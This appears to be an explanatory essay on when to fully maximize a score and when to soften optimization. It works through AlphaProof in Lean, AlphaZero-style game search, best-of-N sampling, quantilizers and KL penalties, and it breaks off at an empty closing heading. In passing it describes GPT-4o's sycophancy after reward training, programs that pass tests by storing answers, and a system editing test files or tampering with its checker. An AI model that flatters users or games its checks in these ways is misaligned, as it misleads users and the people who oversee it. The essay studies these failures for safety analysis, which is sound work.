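# Hard maximization in domains with exact, cheaply checkable objectives

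## What an exact objective is, and what it means to soften optimization

In artificial intelligence, optimization means searching among candidates for one with a high score. The candidates can be moves in a game, steps in a mathematical proof, versions of a program or replies from a chatbot. The score comes from a rule, a program or a learned model that stands in for what people want. More search tends to find higher scores, but whether it also finds better results depends on how closely the score matches what people wanted.

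*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A search ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or when the computing budget runs out. Unless Lean has a bug, extra search cannot make an invalid proof pass, so a longer run only gives the system more chances to find a valid one.

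The other case is ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it, using several reward signals in training, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users have not yet voted on a newly written reply, so this kind of signal can only predict their approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it attributed the change to several adjustments in combination and said the user votes had probably amplified it. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users.

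### Intended objective, specification and checker

A score can go wrong at three layers. The intended objective is what the people who set the task want. The specification is the written form of that objective, such as the rules of a game, a formal theorem statement or a test suite. The checker, or verifier, is the program that checks whether a candidate meets the specification. An objective is exact if the specification matches the intended objective and the checker makes no errors, which real cases only approach. Even a flawless checker can enforce a bad specification. A good specification is also of little use without a checker that can apply it. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company said it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

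Chess comes close to having an exact objective. A researcher usually wants strong play, but the specification is the rules of the game, which allow wins by means other than checkmate. *UniMaia* (2026) tabulates 711,960 games that people played on the website Lichess in March 2014. Players resigned in 37% of them, ran out of time in 33% and delivered checkmate in 27%. A loss on the clock is a real loss under the rules, but it is weak evidence that the loser had the worse position. Testbeds for language models add their own rules. *ChessArena* (2025) scores a game as a draw once it passes 200 moves, even if one side is winning.

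The software that records results also causes trouble. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), some OpenAI reasoning models often failed to answer within a ten-minute limit, and the benchmark's designers could only guess why. They counted these games against the chess engine Dragon 1 as losses, which made some models rank lower when they ran with more reasoning effort. The designers defend this choice because real chess has time limits too. Whether one calls this a checker error or part of the specification, the ranking partly measures something other than the quality of the moves.

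### The end of a game and the middle of one

The rules of chess determine the result of a finished game. In principle, they also determine the value of every earlier position, which is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly from there. Tablebases, which are precomputed tables of these values, exist for positions with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them for positions of up to six pieces to label human moves as errors with certainty. No such table exists for a crowded board, so a program has to estimate the value. The estimate is a number, so it can look exact even when it is meaningless. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), researchers gave the chess program Stockfish a position that was illegal because it had a White pawn on the first rank. Stockfish returned an evaluation of +511 centipawns, an advantage of about five pawns, although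 the position has no true value.

Programs can learn such estimates through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and learned by playing against itself. Each finished game scored −1, 0 or +1 under the rules. A neural network learned from these results to predict the outcome from any position, and it learned from the program's own searches which moves were worth examining.

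These predictions steer a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule for choosing a branch. At each position the program follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's prior probability for it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. The added term is a bonus for moves that look plausible and that the search has seldom visited. When the search reaches a position it has not seen, the network estimates its value, and the program carries that estimate back up the path and updates the averages. After many rounds the program chooses a real move by visit counts.

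Even AlphaZero mostly optimizes an approximate score, its network's value estimates. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves play only as long as these estimates are accurate enough. But errors in them have a limited effect because they can't turn a lost game into a won one. If a bad estimate leads to a bad move and the program loses, the rules record a loss, and training on that result corrects the network. GPT-4o's training had no such final result to correct errors in its approximate score.

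### A theorem in Lean

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that in Lean a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, just as a particular real number is a term of the type of real numbers. Hubert and colleagues give the example of the theorem that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. Its proof is a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. To check the proof, a computer only has to confirm that the function has the correct type.

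People seldom write these terms by hand. They apply tactics, small programs that transform the current goal into simpler ones, until no goals remain, and Lean builds the term in the background. AlphaProof uses tactics as AlphaZero uses moves. A tree search explores sequences of tactics, and the system receives a reward of −1 for each one, which favours short proofs. A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs, so the search prioritizes the one that looks hardest.

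Lean's kernel does the final checking. Bugs elsewhere in Lean are harmless because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out. But a soundness bug in the kernel itself could let someone prove the proposition False, from which any statement follows, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug against the Lean 3 kernel in its whole release history. That record does not simply carry over to Lean 4, the current version, because it is an almost complete rewrite. *Lean4Lean* lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification of the kernel as ways to regain trust. As a precaution, Hubert and colleagues ran every finished proof through the standard Lean program a second time and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three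 built-in axioms.

The specification is less reliable than the kernel. If someone has defined integer multiplication wrongly, the kernel will still accept correct proofs about the wrong operation. Such errors are likely when people or models translate ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. A panel of experts reviewed the language model trained to translate problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and judged its first attempt correct for 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

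How much a faulty translation matters depends on the intended objective. It hardly mattered in training, because the aim was practice and the system could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. At the 2024 Olympiad the aim was to solve the actual problems, and a proof of a mistranslated one could have been useless. Experts wrote those formal statements by hand.

### A program that has to pass tests

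Suppose the task is to make a sorting program faster without changing what it does. The intended objective covers every possible list, but a test suite might contain only twenty. A program that stores the twenty sorted answers and looks them up will pass, probably very fast, without any error in the checker. The specification differs from the intended objective because tests only sample a program's behaviour. The checker can also introduce errors, since it has to run the candidate and time it.

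A proof that the new program gives the same output as the old one on every input would close that gap. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) uses an example from a neighbouring field, the protection of cryptographic hardware, that shows how much more a proof can cover than a finite check. Earlier work had used two automated solvers to check 2²⁵ (about 34 million) cases for one parameter setting, q = 5, and the solvers never disagreed. That is strong evidence for q = 5, but the Lean proofs cover every positive q. The core theorems also require trusting only the small Lean kernel, whereas the earlier result required trusting two solvers with hundreds of thousands of lines of code each. Even with a proof of equivalence, the program's speed would still have to be measured.

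### Hard maximization and the ways to soften it

Hard maximization means taking the highest-scoring candidate found, with no penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour. A simple version is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one the checker scores highest. When the checker only accepts or rejects candidates, as Lean does, hard maximization means searching until one is accepted.

Softening is any deliberate limit on how strongly a system maximizes a score. One form is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, it picks one of the ten best. Strange actions that were improbable to begin with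 stay improbable even if a flaw in the score ranks them highly, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that this bounds the expected harm. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In training on human preferences, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the model maximizes

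expected reward − β · KL(model ‖ reference model),

where the reference is often the same model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still raise its reward, but it pays for making replies likely that the reference considered unlikely. The reward in this setting comes from a learned model of human preference, which makes mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit those mistakes.

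A system can also randomize its choice among good options. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its estimated value, and a temperature setting controls how sharply. At a very low temperature the system nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at a very high one it chooses almost evenly among all actions.

Finally, early stopping ends optimization before the score reaches its maximum. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small simulated environments where they knew both the true reward and the imperfect proxy that the system maximized. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the system optimized the proxy. Given a bound on how far the proxy could differ from the true reward, their stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also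 lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. AlphaProof stops once Lean accepts a proof, but this is not early stopping because the score has already reached its maximum.

### Caution and exploration

Some of these devices also appear in systems designed to get the highest possible score. AlphaZero adds noise to the network's move probabilities during training, and it can choose moves at random in proportion to their visit counts instead of always taking the most visited one. AlphaProof samples its tactics from a distribution, and it samples more of them at positions the search keeps returning to. These methods keep the search from settling too early on a line that only looked good at first. They don't protect against errors in the rules of chess or in Lean.

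Optimization can be softened for caution, to protect against errors in the score, or for exploration, using randomness or diversity during the search to reach a higher score. The two differ in what the system does with the best-scoring candidate it finds. A quantilizer may well pass it over, by design. AlphaProof samples randomly during its search but keeps the first proof that Lean accepts.

The KL penalty can serve either purpose, which causes much confusion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces the learned preference model, which weakens the original reason for the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives another reason, using a toy model with five possible outputs. The first three are correct and have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A trained model that always gives the first output earns a perfect reward, but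 so does one that gives all three correct outputs in their original proportions, with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A small KL penalty favours the second model.

This kind of diversity matters for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Dymetman cites growing evidence that RLVR raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below its level before training. He doubts that the penalty reliably fixes this, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal spread, and weakening the penalty then tends to push the network towards a few outputs. Other researchers drop the penalty because they consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

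Much of the apparent disagreement in the evidence comes from mixing the two purposes, exploration and caution. If a prover improves when its developers add random sampling, exploration helped, but the result doesn't tell us how much caution reduces performance. Similarly, a model that improves when its developers remove a KL penalty was being held back by the penalty in that setting, though diversity may still be useful.

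When an objective is exact, there is no hidden loss for softer optimization to guard against. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) shows formally that an agent can then simply optimize among the actions its base distribution covers. But chess testbeds, Lean translations and test suites are all inexact somewhere, to very different degrees. Two empirical questions remain. Does softening mainly worsen results in these domains, as the theory suggests it should? And how much of the work that AI developers compete over resembles a Lean proof rather than a chatbot's reply?

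## Theory: what softening costs when the check is right, and what it buys when the check is wrong

Suppose a language model has a probability p = 0.001 of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt. For now, the checker is exact, so it accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The base policy is the model before any search or further training. Simple algebra then gives the success rates of best-of-N, a quantilizer and training with a KL penalty.

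### Best-of-N

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, or 0.999. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

That is about 63% for N = 1,000 and 99% for N = 5,000, and it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so its success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than this formula would predict from the average p. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of mathematical word problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

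### A quantilizer on the same problem

Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so a quantilizer ranks the correct answers first, and they make up a fraction p of the base policy's distribution. With q = 0.01, the top 1% that it picks from consists of the 0.1% that is correct and another 0.9% that is wrong. A random pick from it is correct with probability

p / q = 0.001 / 0.01 = 10%.

This formula holds when q is above p. In the other 90% of cases, the quantilizer returns an answer that the checker would reject. More computing power doesn't help, because the choice of q sets the failure rate.

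If q equals p, the top fraction contains only correct answers, so the quantilizer always succeeds and returns each correct answer in proportion to how often the base policy gives it. A program that keeps sampling until the checker accepts something does the same. So with a pass/fail score, best-of-N with an unlimited budget is a quantilizer with q = p.

### A KL penalty on the same problem

Let s be the success rate after training and b the weight of the KL penalty (the β of the earlier formula). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is s.

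All correct answers earn the same reward. The cheapest way to reach a success rate s is therefore to multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, s/p, and the probability of every wrong answer by (1 − s)/(1 − p). The divergence from the base policy is then

KL = s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

and training looks for the s that maximizes s − b · KL. At the maximum, a tiny increase in s adds exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

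1 = b · [ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(p/(1 − p))], or s/(1 − s) = e^(1/b) · p/(1 − p).

The ratio s/(1 − s) is the odds of success, so training multiplies the odds by e^(1/b). Solving for s gives

s = p · e^(1/b) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/b)).

The base policy's odds of success are 1 to 999. With b = 0.1, training multiplies them by about 22,000, to roughly 22 to 1, a success rate of 96%. With b = 0.2, it multiplies them by only 148, and the success rate is 13%. Dymetman proves the general result, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) starts from the same closed form.

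Such a small change in b matters so much because moving from one success in 1,000 to certain success means a divergence of ln(1,000), about 6.9. At b = 0.1 the penalty for that divergence is 0.69, less than the reward of 1 for success. At b = 0.2 the penalty is 1.38, more than the reward, so training stops far short of certain success. An easier problem with p = 0.1 would still reach a 94% success rate at b = 0.2. A single penalty weight applied to a whole training set therefore holds the model back mainly on the problems that are hardest for it.

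Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating the weight from it. A 99% success rate on the example problem requires b to be about 0.087.

Real training takes many steps and may not reach this optimum. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With pass/fail rewards and a KL penalty, the success probability converges to a fixed point that is always above the starting model's. This agrees with the formula, in which s is above p for any penalty weight.

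The formula also assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs where it can't. One candidate policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the base policy's proportions among the correct outputs. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the time. With his numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective once b falls below about 0.06. A lighter penalty therefore raises the success rate by five points but removes most of the variety. The training experiments are needed to tell whether this happens in practice.

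### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Now let the checker accept a wrong answer with probability f. These are false positives. In a million attempts at the example problem, about 1,000 answers are correct and 999,000 are wrong. If f = 0.0001, the checker accepts the 1,000 correct answers and about 100 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted answers are correct. If f = 0.01, it accepts nearly 10,000 wrong ones, and only 9% of the accepted answers are correct. In general the share is

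p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

N does not appear in it. More sampling produces more correct answers and more false positives in the same ratio.

Best-of-N can still improve for a while, because more attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts something at all. Iyengar derives the exact result for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. Its success rate is the share above multiplied by the probability of at least one acceptance. For the example problem this gives:

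| Attempts | Exact checker | f = 0.0001 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 91% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 91% | 9.1% |

The better of the two faulty checkers is almost as good as an exact one when the budget is small, but its errors limit the system's performance as the budget grows. The results in the last column are worse than they look, because after 1,000 attempts the system nearly always returns an answer, and that answer is wrong ten times out of eleven.

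False negatives, where the checker rejects correct answers, do less damage. If an otherwise exact checker rejects half of the correct answers, the system needs about twice as many attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point. The researchers say a checker might reject every correct solution to some problem, but they do not know whether this happens in practice.

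With a pass/fail score, softening can't improve the ratio of correct answers to false positives. Both score 1, so a quantilizer or a KL penalty raises or lowers their probabilities by the same factor. Softening therefore reduces false positives only by reducing correct answers in the same proportion. At f = 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a correct answer 1% of the time and a false positive 10% of the time.

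Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and accepting a wrong answer loses C. Searching is worthwhile if C is below p / ((1 − p) · f), which is about 10 for f = 0.0001 and about 0.1 for f = 0.01. For a single problem with a known p, this threshold doesn't depend on N, so if the first attempt is worth making, the thousandth is too, ignoring the compute it uses.

With graded scores, however, Iyengar shows that when a system returns the highest-scoring candidate, its success rate tends towards the fraction of answers at the very top of the scale that are correct. That fraction may be higher or lower than the average among all answers that score well. If it is lower, the hardest maximization gives worse results than a milder version, and people designed softening for this situation.

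Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fool at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, if voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

### Coverage and correctness in experiments

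The best-known evidence for repeated sampling is *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models that are now outdated and measured coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one successful attempt. With the small model Gemma-2B, coverage on a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

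These gains depend on a checker that can identify the successful attempt. On MATH, Brown and colleagues used the answer key to measure coverage, but not to choose answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tested three ways of choosing an answer without the key, majority voting and two methods based on a learned reward model, and the best improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that majority voting returns the model's most common answer, so extra samples don't help if that answer is wrong.

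*When More Sampling Hurts* calls a perfect, general checker a rare exception and lists proof assistants, answer keys and test suites as the domains that have one. Test suites don't really belong on that list because, as the paper itself acknowledges, a wrong answer can pass a finite suite. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) objects more broadly that most studies of best-of-N assume an accurate checker, which is rarely available in practice.

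Brown and colleagues counted a SWE-bench Lite problem as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The tests therefore both picked the winning attempt and graded it, so a false positive counted as a success. They found other faults in the tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code. In the programming competition set, 35 of 122 problems came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Their experiments with Lean proofs avoid most of these difficulties.

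Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They then graded the accepted programs with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it was accepted because the original tests contained no decimals.

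They drew at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. This follows from the ceiling derived above. More attempts cannot close the gap if a strong model's first attempt is more likely to be correct than a weak model's accepted answer.

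The models in this experiment are now outdated, but the inequality applies to any pair of models. How much it matters depends on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues report that a subset of badly tested tasks largely drove their result. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The hidden tests also had faults. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because every accepted program from every model had failed the extended suite, mainly due to a bug in the comparison of large numbers.

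### Why a few attempts can be best

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, ignoring the cost of computing. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

This is consistent with the earlier result that, on a single problem, every attempt is worth as much as the first. A benchmark contains many problems, and their difficulty is unknown. Easy problems get a correct answer within a few attempts, so the problems still open after that are mostly hard, and on hard problems a larger share of accepted answers is wrong.

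A simple model in the same paper, with values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, illustrates this. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The checker accepts a quarter of wrong programs. About 96% of accepted programs are then correct on easy tasks, but only 37% on hard ones. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, a second attempt is still worth making on average, but a third is not.

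Stopping after a few attempts is one kind of softening that helps even with a pass/fail score, because it works as a crude way of declining hard problems. The benefit varies between models. In the Code Llama family, the share of false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. If a problem gets its first accepted answer only after N attempts, the chance that this answer is wrong is roughly N times f. With f = 0.0001, an answer that took 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of being wrong. Human experts rechecked samples of accepted answers and found that the share of false positives did rise with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated this share.

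In October 2026, Iyengar retested the link between a model's ability and false positives on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a set of competitive programming problems. Iyengar found that f, the chance that a wrong answer passes, rises as models improve. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which falls as models improve.

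A strong model's accepted answers can be wrong less often than a weak model's, even if its mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass the check, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. About 19% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the strong model's.

### The quantilizer guarantee

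False positives are errors about whether an answer is right, but a score can also leave out a harm altogether. MIRI's standard example, in its announcement of the quantilizer paper, is an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

The quantilizer limits this kind of damage because it never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. Suppose each action does some amount of hidden damage, which can be zero but not negative. The expected damage is the sum of each action's damage multiplied by its probability. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the expected damage is at most 1/q times that of the base policy.

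For example, suppose one action does 1,000 units of damage and the base policy takes it once in a million decisions. The base policy's expected damage is 0.001 per decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected damage of at most 0.1. If the damaging action has the highest score, a perfect maximizer takes it every time and does 1,000 units of damage per decision. Best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the base policy does, so with N = 100 it has the same bound as this quantilizer. On the running example, it succeeds almost as often (9.5% against 10%).

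The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The base policy must itself be fairly harmless, because a bound of a hundred times its harm is of little use if that harm is large. The agent must sample from that policy or a good copy of it, and it must treat a whole plan as a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately, at q = 0.1, could follow a particular ten-step plan up to ten billion times as often as the base policy would.

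For a quantilizer to give the best guarantee, the hidden part of the objective must also be mostly bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that some quantilizer gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden harms do not. If the harms have a limit and the benefits do not, either maximizing the score or copying the base policy is better. If neither has a limit, only copying gives any guarantee. *Another view of quantilizers* reaches a similar result to the first case by assuming that the score is accurate on average over the base policy's actions, but could be badly wrong about any rare one. The choice with the best worst case is then a quantilizer, or not acting if even the quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result.

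Carey also ran three small experiments, in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. In all three, a system trained to maximize the given score exploited it and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. Plain imitation of human players, with no optimization, achieved much of the same gain over maximization. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other control task and in the pinball game, the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee.

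### When there is nothing hidden

In the case that favours quantilizers, and with no hidden benefits, Carey's guarantee says that the real performance is at least

expected score − k/q,

where k is the largest average hidden loss that the base policy could have. If k is zero, the second term vanishes for every q. Only the expected score remains, and a smaller q can only raise it. The insurance then has a price and never pays out. In the running example, choosing q = 0.01 instead of q = 0.001 reduces the success rate from 100% to 10% and prevents no harm.

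For pass/fail scores, the expected score is p/q as long as q is at least p, so the guarantee is (p − k)/q. If k is smaller than p, the guarantee improves as q shrinks, until q = p. With p = 0.001 and k = 0.0001, it is 0.09 at q = 0.01 and 0.9 at q = 0.001. If k is larger than p, the guarantee is negative for every q, and the least bad choice is q = 1, which leaves the base policy unchanged. An intermediate q is never the best, and a quantilizer with q = p does the same as sampling until the checker accepts, so the choice is between searching until a candidate passes and not searching. Intermediate settings can be worthwhile for graded scores, such as profit or running time, where candidates keep scoring higher and the highest scores may be the most suspect.

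k can be nonzero even when the score is exact in the everyday sense of being precise. A brokerage can record an agent's profit to the cent, but the record will not include a market crash. A proof that a faster program always returns the same output as the old one does not show whether anyone can maintain the new program. Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives also tended to break the formatting rules in the prompt, such as naming conventions, which the tests did not check. Such omissions make an objective inexact, and improving the checker will not reveal them.

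### When hard maximization is the best choice

Hard maximization is optimal if the score covers everything that people care about, including side effects and the cost of the search itself, and if the checker makes no errors. The system must also be able to raise the score only by finding better candidates. If it can edit the test file or interfere with the checker, then searching harder includes searching for ways to do that. Finally, one good answer must be enough, which may not be true in training, where developers may want a variety of answers.

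Few if any real domains meet all of these conditions. Test suites let some wrong programs through. Chess comes close for a whole game, but not for the choice of a single move, which rests on an estimate. The closest match is probably a Lean proof of a statement that experts have carefully checked, produced on an isolated machine for someone who only needs to know whether the statement is true. Even then, there is a small risk of a kernel bug or a faulty statement, and Lean cannot check whether a mathematician would learn anything from the proof.

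So the strict answer is no, but hard maximization can still be the better choice with an imperfect checker. With pass/fail scores, false positives and hidden harms must be rare compared with correct answers, so the required accuracy depends on the problem. For 99% of accepted answers to be correct when one attempt in a thousand succeeds (p = 0.001), the checker can accept at most about one wrong answer in 100,000. When only one attempt in a million succeeds, the limit is about one in 100 million. A checker that is accurate enough for easy problems may therefore be far too inaccurate for hard ones, where extra search helps most.

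## Experiments that give game-playing programs more search

A program can usually reliably check who won a finished game, so most of the uncertainty is in its estimate of who will win an unfinished one. Experiments with games therefore show what more search does when the final result is reliable and only the estimate guiding the search can be wrong.

### How search corrects an estimate

Suppose a chess program's network gives move A a 70% chance of winning and move B a 60% chance, but A allows the opponent to checkmate at once. Without search, the program plays A. In an AlphaZero-style search, each visit follows one path down the tree and evaluates one new position. The first visit to A records 0.70. If the second reaches the checkmate, that position scores 0 under the rules, and A's average drops to 0.35, below B's 0.60.

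Most visits stop long before the end of the game, but they still help if later positions are easier to evaluate. A network's evaluation may be wrong for a position halfway through an exchange of pieces and right for the next one. But the search also relies on the same network to choose which replies to examine, so if the network assigns a very low probability to a checkmating reply, the search may need many visits before trying it.

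*Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish chess project, reports how much Stockfish gains from access to exact tablebase values for positions with up to six pieces. The gain was 14 to 17 points in versions 6 to 11 on the Elo rating scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. It fell to 7 Elo in version 12, which introduced a neural network for evaluation, and to about 3 in version 15. By then, search with the learned estimate was almost as good as knowing the true values in these endgames.

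### Trading training for search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones (2021) chose Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because board size controls the difficulty. MoHex, a Hex program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play to zero on the Elo scale.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Each of the 2,800 saved snapshots played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size. The best snapshots played about as well as MoHex.

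The programs normally used a search tree of 64 positions. Jones then varied the tree size from 1 to 512 positions on the 9×9 board, without further training. Larger trees substantially improved play. Each snapshot's Elo followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends, and perfect play limits how much more search can improve a program.

Training and search could also replace each other. Ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less test-time compute at the same strength, until the search shrank to a single position. At this rate, a program that needs a tree of 450 positions would need only 30 after ten times as much training. Jones had expected the same gain in strength to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search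 only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. The better use of compute also depends on how much the program will play, because training is done once and search is repeated at every move.

Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo until programs neared perfect play. Jones summarizes this as a program with twice its opponent's compute winning about two-thirds of the time, and compares it to a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins this game exactly two-thirds of the time. The toy game is best-of-N with an exact score, though Jones says its resemblance to the results may be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate, because 500 Elo per tenfold increase implies that a program with twice the compute wins about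 70% of the time.

### Straight lines in other games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and must rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until play was close to perfect. Ten times more compute added about 220 Elo, so a program trained with twice its opponent's compute would score about 59%. The slope in Hex was more than twice as steep. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they suggest it may come from the type of game or the design of the networks.

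They also compared the networks' predictions with those of a program that solves the games. A network's prediction error on these test positions was a poor guide to how its playing strength would grow. A lower average error does not necessarily mean better play, perhaps because some errors matter much more than others.

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues found similar lines in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. To calculate Elo, they had every pair of agents play the same levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win. For each tenfold increase in training compute, Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. When extended to runs with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, ten times more than any run in the main experiment, the lines overestimated Elo by about 80 points in both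 games.

The study supports predictable returns to training, but it did not test search during play because these agents used no tree search. The results also depended heavily on the choice of scale. The average game score did not fit a straight line in Craftax, and in both games it gave worse predictions than Elo. A steady gain in Elo means the odds of beating another agent grow by a constant factor, which does not imply steady progress on the task itself.

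### Elo per doubling in chess and Go

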